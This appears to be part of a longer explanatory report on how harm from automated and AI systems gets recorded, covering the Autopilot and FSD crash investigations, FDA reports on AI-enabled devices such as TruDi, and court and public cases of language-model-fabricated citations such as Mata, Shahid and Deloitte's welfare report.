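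Uber faced the same trade-off as Omnilert. Its engineers had added the one-second pause because the system often detected dangers that were not there. They had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while their system was driving.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to catch whatever the software missed. She had been looking at a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing factor. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

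Brown's death may not have been the first in a car with a system like Autopilot switched on, though it is often called that. Gao Yaning died in January 2016 when his Tesla hit a road sweeper in Hebei, China. Chinese state television reported the case that September, and Tesla said the car was too badly damaged to transmit data showing whether Autopilot was on. So it can be hard to identify the first case even among fatal car crashes, which police nearly always record.

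### The Standing General Order

NHTSA responded to such gaps by ordering named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. It first issued the order in June 2021, and the current version is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The order covers *Level 2* systems and *automated driving systems* (ADS). A Level 2 system, such as Autopilot, can steer and control the car's speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road throughout. An ADS is meant to do all the driving, at least under some conditions. A prototype counts as an ADS even with a safety operator aboard, so Uber would have had to report Herzberg's death if the order had been in force.

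| Most serious result of the crash | Level 2 | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Within five days |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report | Monthly |
| Smaller property damage | No report | Monthly, in certain circumstances |

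A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began. When NHTSA examined an early group of Autopilot crashes, it found that the system had given up control less than a second before impact on average, according to Fortune (2022). Counting only crashes in which the system was still running at impact would have excluded many of them.

The five-day deadline starts when the company learns of the crash, even if it learns from a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it has not verified the claim or disagrees with it. The penalty for failing to report is up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

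The 2025 amendment, which took effect on 16 June that year, relaxed the rules. Before then, companies had one day to report the most severe crashes. They also had to report Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, even with no injury or airbag deployment. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says the changes reduce unnecessary burdens while keeping the safety benefits. In FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the changes were also meant to let companies develop automated vehicles faster. The amendment makes trends hard to interpret, because a drop in Level 2 reports after June 2025 could simply mean that companies no longer have to report some crashes.

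### Autopilot and the drivers who were supposed to watch it

NHTSA opened its main Autopilot investigation in August 2021, after a run of crashes involving Teslas with the system in use. The investigation began with 11 collisions at emergency scenes, many of them marked with flares, cones or flashing lights. By the end, NHTSA staff had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows.

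| What investigators concluded | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | – |
| Driver probably turned off the steering without realising | 111 | – |
| Full Self-Driving beta was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | – |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot was unrelated or not fully on | 81 | 7 |
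| Not enough evidence to tell | 131 | 4 |

The last three rows cover 377 crashes, including 15 of the 29 fatal ones. A count of 956 "Autopilot crashes" would therefore include many that Autopilot probably did not cause. The strongest evidence concerns the 211 frontal collisions, which killed 14 people and injured 49.

For 109 of these collisions, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the danger. It was five seconds or more in 59 collisions, including 19 where it was at least ten, and under two seconds in only eight. A car at 70 miles per hour covers about 156 metres in five seconds, so most of these drivers had time to brake or at least slow down a lot. But in 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

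One of the later deaths was much like Brown's. In July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a truck that was turning across its path. In March that year, another Model Y had seriously injured a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the truck and the bus in time to avoid each crash or make it less severe.

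Many of the drivers who crashed had been meeting Autopilot's requirement to keep their hands on the wheel. Hand position is weak evidence of where someone is looking, and people are bad at watching a machine that almost always gets things right. NHTSA also found that Autopilot resisted drivers' attempts to steer and switched its steering off if they persisted, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving. Other companies' systems let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on drivers with wide freedom to use Autopilot.

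In the closing document, NHTSA linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse by drivers. The defect it identified was therefore mainly that Tesla had done too little to keep drivers ready to correct Autopilot when it overlooked trucks. This seems right for a Level 2 system, whose makers admit that it will miss things. But the car did miss them, and one that recognised the truck in Warrenton would have needed less from its driver.

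Tesla recalled just over two million vehicles in December 2023, though it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. A software update made alerts more prominent, added checks on drivers and suspended Autosteer for those who repeatedly ignored the warnings. In April 2024, NHTSA began examining whether the update was good enough, because some cars had crashed after receiving it, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

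### The Benavides verdict

In August 2025, a Miami jury had to decide who should pay for a death in a crash involving Autopilot, a question a regulator can leave open when it finds a defect. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

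The jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible. The company owed about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. It had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) describes this as the first major win for plaintiffs against Tesla in a death case involving Autopilot.

Tesla's best argument is that McGee was not looking at the road and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of speed. On that account, he caused the crash and the software was almost irrelevant. The plaintiffs reply that Tesla misled him about what Autopilot could do and that defects in the car contributed (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The two accounts are partly compatible, and the jury's split of the blame suggests that it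 accepted some of each. McGee was reckless, but he may have been more so because he thought the car would stop.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then took the case to a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page describes a brief supporting Tesla, which opposes holding car companies liable for omitting features that are not standard in the industry.

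Three Republican-led states have filed a brief asking the court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). If the court calculated the cap from Tesla's own $43 million share, the total would fall to about $172 million. Tesla was still seeking a complete reversal on 9 November 2026, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

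### Full Self-Driving in late 2026

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a more capable Tesla product that also drives on city streets. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system. NHTSA's two main investigations of it both concern what the software fails to detect or obey, as well as whether drivers are paying attention.

One investigation concerns poor visibility. FSD relies on cameras, and sun glare, fog or dust can obscure their view, so Tesla added software meant to detect this and warn the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 based on four crashes. In March 2026 it moved the case to the more serious engineering analysis stage after finding nine relevant crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view,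 or did not warn the driver until just before impact. In crashes identified through Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla has been working on a fix. By its own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The new stage of the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and will examine how the updates perform, according to NHTSA (2026).

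Tesla submitted its mandatory report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing the update the next day. The delay does not by itself show that Tesla broke the rules, because the deadline depends on when the company learned of the crash. In August 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into late Tesla reports. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection.

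The other investigation began in October 2025 and concerns traffic violations. NHTSA started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Carrier Management (2025). In six of the reports, a Tesla with FSD on drove through a red light and then crashed. NHTSA says the violations seem to happen most often at intersections, though it is also looking at behaviour near oncoming traffic and railway crossings. It sent Tesla a detailed request for information in December (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

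Neither investigation appears to have led to a recall so far, and the public can see little of the evidence. Nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility investigation either were fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

Crashes like those that prompted the original Autopilot investigation may still be happening. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past cones and flares into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends stresses that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was running. This should therefore not yet count as an FSD crash.

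### How medical device reports work

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has required companies to report harm for decades. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes most of these reports in a database called MAUDE.

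Recalls are recorded separately from adverse-event reports. Usually the company starts one by removing a product, correcting it or issuing a warning, and the FDA then grades the danger. Class I means the product could well cause serious harm or death, and Class III means it is unlikely to harm anyone. A recall is better evidence of a fault than an adverse-event report, because someone has decided that the product needs correcting.

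*More than algorithms* (Lyell and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 MAUDE reports on devices that use machine learning. Only 16 per cent described harm to a patient, while another 66 per cent described hazards that could have caused harm. Problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor-quality image, contributed to 82 per cent of events. Mistakes in using the devices made up only 7 per cent of events but were about four times as likely to cause harm as faults in the devices themselves. In cars, too, the outcome depends heavily on what people do with the system.

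Medical device reports often lack the detail needed to show whether AI contributed to the event. For a 2024 study, Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports on AI-enabled devices and judged that 108 might involve the AI. Another 148 did not contain enough information to decide. A device that uses machine learning can still fail for other reasons, such as a cracked cable, and the reporting form did not ask companies to distinguish those failures from AI errors.

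Totals can also reflect a few unusual products. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) found 943 adverse-event reports for AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023, but a handful of devices accounted for nearly all of them. Products that never went through the FDA, such as Epic's sepsis model, can be missing from the reports.

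*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been involved in 182 recalls, most commonly because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that testing before sale had missed problems that soon appeared in ordinary use. Many of the recalled devices had reached the market without a clinical study.

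### AI in sinus surgery

The most serious allegations about an AI-enabled device in these records concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are on a scan of the patient's head. Surgeons use it in sinus operations, where they work through the nose close to the brain and major arteries. Acclarent, then owned by Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the system in 2021. Integra LifeSciences bought Acclarent in 2024.

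In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of AI-enabled medical devices, including TruDi, a system that shows surgeons the position of their instruments. In roughly the three years before AI was added to TruDi, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards, the agency received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them in operations where TruDi had allegedly shown the wrong position for an instrument. One surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two other patients had strokes after injuries to a major artery.

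If the display was wrong, the surgeon could have injured the patient before anyone could ask for a second opinion, because a surgeon who cannot see past a wall of bone relies on the screen to know what lies behind it. This position is much harder than that of a radiologist, who can look at an image again. But a surgeon also has anatomical landmarks and a camera view, so an injury does not prove that the display caused it.

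The two stroke patients sued in Texas. One lawsuit alleges that the system was safer before the AI was added and that Acclarent had aimed for only 80 per cent accuracy in some of the new technology. Integra told Reuters that the reports show only that someone was using TruDi during an operation in which something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. Johnson & Johnson referred questions to Integra.

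Integra is right about what an adverse-event report can establish. But reports rose from under three a year to about 25, and that increase needs an explanation. More hospitals may have been using TruDi, staff may have become more likely to report problems, or the AI may have made the system worse. Counts of operations before and after the change would help distinguish these explanations, but the FDA's public records do not include them.

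Manufacturers of other products in the Reuters investigation gave similar replies. One report claimed that Sonio Detect, software for prenatal ultrasound, had mislabelled parts of the fetus. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, said the report did not indicate a safety issue. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, and the company attributed some of these to user confusion. None of the reports on either product described an injured patient, so they are closer to hazards than to incidents.

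### Why the totals are not rates

To compare the safety of two products, we need to know how often people use them. NHTSA's order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so NHTSA does not adjust the crash counts for either. A company with a million cars will usually report more crashes than one with a thousand, even if its cars are safer. The FDA records also lack the total number of operations or scans done with each device.

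The companies also differ in how much they know about crashes. Tesla's cars can send crash data automatically, while most other Level 2 manufacturers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to tell them. A company with better data will tend to report more crashes and so look more dangerous. Tesla's data is also incomplete, because a car may be out of mobile coverage, the crash may break its antenna, and Tesla generally receives data only when an airbag or similar device fires. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of through this data.

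A report also does not show what caused a crash. In June 2026, a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed someone inside. The driver told deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that, in what appears to be the same case, the NTSB later found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Anyone who had counted the crash as an Autopilot error in June would have had to reconsider.

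Tesla uses its own mileage data to argue that its systems are safe. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 993,000 miles without it. It put the American average at one per 702,000 miles. Tesla makes a similar case for FSD to European regulators in its *Article 39* dashboard, claiming equivalent or superior safety on various measures.

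The comparison with the American average is the weakest part. Tesla's published rates usually count crashes in which an airbag or similar device fired, and NHTSA found that only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment. If a company compared its airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes, its cars would seem about five and a half times safer than average even if they crashed just as often. Teslas are also newer than most cars on American roads, and new cars have better brakes and more safety features.

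Comparing Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas driven manually avoids those problems but leaves a large one, because drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile. In an invented example, Teslas have one crash per 4 million miles on motorways and one per 800,000 miles on other roads, with or without Autopilot. If 95 per cent of Autopilot miles and 20 per cent of manual miles are on motorways, Autopilot will average one crash per 3.3 million miles and manual driving one per 950,000. Autopilot then looks three and a half times safer, even though it has no effect on the crash rate on either type of road.

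Drivers can also take over when a situation looks difficult, which leaves the easier miles to the software. After a driver takes over, a crash still counts against the system for five seconds under Tesla's definition, 30 under NHTSA's order and 15 in the visibility investigation. In 12 of 55 crashes where the driver seemed to have switched off the automated steering by accident, the crash came at least five seconds later, so a five-second rule could miss some of these.

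This evidence does not prove that Autopilot or FSD is more dangerous than an ordinary driver. Both could prevent crashes that never appear in any record. Tesla may be right that a supervised system is safer overall, but outsiders cannot tell from the figures it publishes. In July 2026, NHTSA used *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) to ask Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, separated by vehicle model and by whether FSD, Autopilot or a human was driving. Those figures would supply much of the mileage data needed to calculate crash rates, but a fair comparison would also need the miles divided by type of road.

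## Court and public records of fabricated sources

A false citation is easier to study than a car crash or a failed operation because the error is in a written document that anyone can look up. Since 2023, courts have found more than 2,000 filings and other papers containing material that a language model made up. Fabricated material has also appeared in a consultancy's report to the Australian government and a British police force's advice on a football match. Most of the recorded penalties have fallen on the people who failed to check, but the few cases in which someone else suffered a loss matter more here.

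### How a model invents a case

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, based on the text so far. An American legal citation has fixed slots: two parties, a volume number, a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. This pattern appears so often in training data that the model reproduces it reliably. A minor case may appear only once or twice, and the model often retains too little to connect the right names with the right numbers. When a user asks for a case that supports an argument, the model can still fill every slot with something likely, and nothing in the process checks that the citation refers to a real judgment.

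In 2025, a federal judge cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist. Each part of the citation was plausible. It gave volume 503, page 422, and the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit in 1974. The Fourth Circuit covers Virginia, where Norfolk is, and that court decided school segregation cases involving the Norfolk board in the decade before 1974.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris who collects these cases, gave a similar explanation in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). He said a model can easily produce fake citations because citations follow a template, and since no lawyer knows every past case, the only way to tell whether a citation is real is to look it up.

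Asking a model to check its own work can produce more fabrications. A Louisiana lawyer learned from his clerk that a draft written with Claude contained fabricated quotations. He asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations. Tools that search a legal database before answering are less prone to fabrication, though they also hallucinated in the audit by Magesh and Surani.

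### Mata, Ayinde and after

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyers had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT, and in March 2023 they filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist. Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the court. When the judge asked for copies, Mata's lawyers submitted purported opinions that ChatGPT had also written.

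In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He punished them largely for standing by the cases after others had questioned whether the cases were real.

We know all this because it happened in court. Avianca's lawyers had a reason to look up the citations, the training to do so and access to the databases, and the judge then had to record what had happened. Someone who gets a false answer from a chatbot at home usually has no opponent with a reason to check it.

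*Mata v. Avianca* is the famous case, but Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists an earlier one. In a Western Australian appeal decided on 8 May 2023, a man without a lawyer cited fictitious authorities. The judges suspected that he had used ChatGPT but did not establish it.

In the leading English judgment, *Ayinde* (June 2025), the High Court dealt with two cases together. In the first, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against the London borough of Haringey. When the council's lawyers asked for copies, the claimant's side dismissed the problem as cosmetic. The barrister denied using generative AI, and the court did not determine where the fake cases came from. In the second, a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done the research himself with AI tools, and his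 solicitor, who should have checked it, relied on it.

The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that the worst conduct could amount to contempt of court or even a crime. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism still found at least 25 cases in England and Wales with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems in judgments published in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). In one of them, a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on an invented ruling.

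In November 2026 it emerged that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response generated during an internet search, according to a report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court* (guestposter, 2026). If so, lawyers can now pick up fabricated cases from an internet search without opening a chatbot.

### What Charlotin's database counts

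Charlotin includes a decision if the court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds, or implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough, although he does include some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. He does not try to track every fake citation.

| Date of count | Cases |
|---|---|
| About May 2025 | 129 |
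| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The first figure comes from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025) and the last from Vaquill, which sells legal data. More people use the models, judges now know what to look for, and readers send cases to Charlotin, so the rise does not show that models are getting worse.

Charlotin almost certainly misses many cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons: nobody spots some hallucinations, judges don't mention others in their decisions, and most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely reach the legal databases. National counts also vary with what they include. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts suspected as well as confirmed cases and had reached 100 by late October 2026.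 Charlotin had 59 for Britain that June.

Of the 1,492 American entries as of October, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. About 20 involved others, including experts, judges and prosecutors. The number of American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

A few of the recorded cases involve expert witnesses. In one, a lawsuit over Minnesota's law against election deepfakes, a Stanford misinformation specialist gave evidence for the state about the dangers of AI. His declaration cited articles that GPT-4o had made up, and the judge excluded the declaration in January 2025. The state still defeated the request to suspend the law.

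The product responsible usually cannot be identified. Vaquill found a tool named in only 117 of the lawyers' entries. About half of those mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, and some mentioned products sold specifically to lawyers.

### What it costs the person who filed it

The database includes cases that led to no sanction, although people sometimes describe it as a list of sanctions. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, or about one in five. A total of 158 entries involved a payment, with a median of $3,000. The largest was $110,204, in an Oregon case where the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported, which the judge called a cover-up. These sums include opponents' legal fees as well as fines.

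Lawyers who admitted their mistakes generally received lighter penalties. In *Dec v. Mullin* (2026), a lawyer had copied two invented cases from somebody else's brief. The federal appeals court only admonished him, because he was contrite and the cases supported an undisputed point, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026). A Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, of which he served 90 days.

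People without lawyers may harm their own cases when they file fabricated citations. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted by Willison (2025), considers it a scandal that AI tools have damaged the cases of so many people who could not afford a lawyer. It is hard to say how much damage the tools did, because courts dismiss many complaints from people without lawyers. In June 2023, a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a man who had cited two invented cases and ordered him to pay the other side's costs, but his complaint might have failed even with accurate citations. In the Western Australian appeal, the judges found no merit in the man's arguments, even apart from the fictitious authorities.

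### When a client or an opponent pays

Opponents nearly always lose some time and money searching for cases that don't exist. Clients lose their cases less often than one might expect. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that some lawyers still win despite the hallucinations because they are right on the merits. The Louisiana judge who fined the lawyer $1,000 also granted part of his motion. Mata did lose his claim, but because the real time limit had expired.

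*Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* is a clearer example. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York entered a default judgment against Affable Avenue, without deciding the merits, because its lawyer had kept filing false citations after warnings. The client did lose because of fabricated cases, but only after repeated misconduct by its lawyer, so the case is a poor example of one ordinary mistake doing serious harm.

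It is more worrying when a judge believes an invented case, as seems to have happened in Georgia. Nimat Shahid had moved to Texas after separating from her husband, Sufyan Esaam. He started divorce proceedings in 2022 and, saying he could not find her, notified her by publishing a notice. The court granted the divorce. In October 2023 she asked it to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The reply from her husband's lawyer cited two fictitious cases, and the trial court relied on both in its order refusing to reopen the divorce.

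The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order. American trial judges often sign orders written by the winning side, which saves time but removes a check. On appeal, Shahid pointed out the fictitious cases. The lawyer did not address them and filed a brief in which 11 of 15 citations were invented or irrelevant, including one cited to support a request for legal fees.

Watkins (2025) wrote for the appeals court in *Shahid v. Esaam* that it could not meaningfully review an order that cited fabricated cases. The court cancelled the order, required a new hearing and imposed a $2,500 penalty on the lawyer, the maximum it could. It suspected that AI was involved but made no finding about who or what had inserted the cases.

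Shahid suffered real harm, though a court could still undo it. She lost a ruling on whether her divorce was valid and had to pay for an appeal to get a proper hearing. The appeals court agreed to take the case on 18 July 2024, according to the Court of Appeals of Georgia's *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam* (2024), and ruled on 30 June 2025, so the faulty order stood for more than eleven months. She might still have lost if both sides had cited genuine authorities. A commentator quoted by Akron Legal News (2025) contrasted the case with earlier ones, in which lawyers or judges had caught the fakes before they did real harm. If that is right, *Shahid* is the first publicly known ruling in which fake authorities did real harm before anyone caught them.

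### Errors that start with the judge

In Mississippi, a judge's own order contained invented material. On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted the law and cited statements from people who did not exist. The state's lawyers complained within two days, and he replaced the order.

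Wingate (2025) later explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help with a draft, which the court had issued by mistake before anyone reviewed it. This explains the first order but not the second, which still contained *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025) drew attention to that citation within ten days. Wingate's October letter did not mention the citation.

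Wingate then issued a longer-lasting injunction that incorporated the corrected order. According to the opinion quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), the appeals court learned only at the hearing that the corrected order still contained an invented case. On 22 October 2026, the appeals court cancelled the injunction and gave the case to another judge.

A false citation that bloggers had spotted in July 2025 remained in a federal court's orders for over a year. However, the hallucination may not explain why the state law was on hold for fifteen months. Extracts in The National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) show that the appeals court also thought Wingate had got the law badly wrong, and he might well have blocked the state law without Perplexity.

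A second federal judge admitted in 2025 that staff had used AI for a faulty order, according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* (2026). Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an Oklahoma state judge told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that his order cited two non-existent cases.

### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

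Government reports cite sources much as court filings do, but there is no opposing party to check them. In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a review by the consultancy Deloitte, for which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. The review examined the automated system that penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or other obligations.

The report reviewed whether an automated welfare system was following the law. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, recognised that some of the works it cited did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from the judgment in Deanna Amato's case, which had ended Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme.

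That October, Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o for part of the work, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the substance and recommendations had not changed. Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on an undisclosed and unreliable method.

Both have a point, because a finding about computer code can be right even if a footnote is wrong, but readers had been relying on the footnotes to judge how careful the work was. No known decision to cut or restore anyone's payment was based on the invented sources. On that evidence, the harm was wasted public money. There was also a larger risk that officials would misjudge the penalty system because of a false account of the law.

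### The match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no away supporters present. A safety advisory group, which brings together the council, the police and other bodies, had advised the club not to give away supporters tickets. A West Midlands Police report to the group mentioned an earlier Maccabi match against West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force had not used AI and blamed a Google search, then wrote to say that the error had come from Microsoft's Copilot, as Sky Sports reported.

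Many accounts treat this as a ban based on an AI hallucination. The dates in Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of police forces, make that doubtful:

- 7 October: police brief the group orally, without serious inaccuracies.
- 10 October: a police letter to the group's chair exaggerates Maccabi fans' part in disorder in Amsterdam the year before.
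- 16 October: police brief the group again, and it advises a ban.
- 24 October: after public criticism, the group considers the question afresh, using a written police report that includes the West Ham match.

So the group had not been told about the invented match when it first advised the ban. The IOPC, the police watchdog, writes that the 24 October document "underpinned" the decision, but this can be true only of the later decision to keep the ban. Cooke thinks the commanders would have had the report's inaccurate claims in mind when they recommended the ban, so the false match may have had some influence earlier.

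The sentence about West Ham was also the least serious of the report's errors. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies and traced only this one to AI. Another was a claim that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police said that one person had gone into a canal, and that he was a Maccabi supporter. That claim did far more to make the fans look dangerous than the West Ham sentence, which alleged no trouble. Cooke attributed the pattern to confirmation bias. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee could not rule out political influence, according to Jewish News' *Ex-police chief and three other officers under investigation*.

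The group would probably have advised the ban without Copilot. Barring fans from a match falls short of serious harm as defined here, even though many British Jews saw it as an attack on their community. The hallucination did more damage to the police. Guildford retired in January 2026, and in August the IOPC said it was investigating him and two others for possible gross misconduct. One of the others is a staff member who allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings.

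### How much goes unnoticed

The 2,184 court decisions in the database are good evidence that fabricated citations are frequent. They don't show that most are caught, because the database contains only the ones that somebody caught. The number missed would be about 115 if the database held 95 per cent of all cases, and 2,184 if it held half.

Other evidence suggests that the checks work fairly well in contested cases between well-resourced lawyers and less well elsewhere. Avianca's lawyers found the fake cases in about two weeks. But in *Dec v. Mullin* the opposing lawyers missed both invented cases, and the judges criticised them for it. In Georgia a trial judge signed an order that cited two invented cases. The risk is probably highest when one side has no lawyer or never turns up, as is common in debt and eviction disputes, because a busy judge may be the only person who could catch a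 false citation.

Invented cases are also the easiest legal hallucinations to catch, because looking one up shows whether it exists. If a model cites a real case for a point the court never decided, somebody has to read the judgment to notice. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) warns of arguments that subtly harm the client, which may contain no false citation.

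Outside the courts, detection has depended on luck. Deloitte's report was public and happened to reach an academic who knew the literature. The police report drew scrutiny because the ban had become an international controversy. Most consultancy reports and police intelligence notes get no such scrutiny, and the people they affect may never see them. After its full inspection, the inspectorate recommended that chief constables put robust quality checks on any intelligence prepared with AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

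Some courts have started to require checks too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Such a rule relies on the same people who failed to check in the first place. To learn how many fabrications get through, a court could look up every citation in a few hundred randomly chosen closed cases, including citations in orders its own judges signed.

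## Medical case reports and lawsuits over chatbot advice

When someone acts on a chatbot's answer at home, the only record is a private conversation, so outsiders usually learn of it only if that person falls ill, sues or dies. What the public knows about harm from such answers therefore comes from a tribunal decision about an air fare, a few medical case reports and a growing number of lawsuits, most of them undecided.

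The cases involve three ways a chatbot can cause harm. A person may act on a false statement. Reassurance from the chatbot may persuade someone with a serious illness to delay seeing a doctor. Or someone may come to rely on a chatbot emotionally over months, and its replies may worsen a fragile state of mind even if they contain few factual mistakes. Some of the lawsuits involve more than one.

### Air Canada's chatbot

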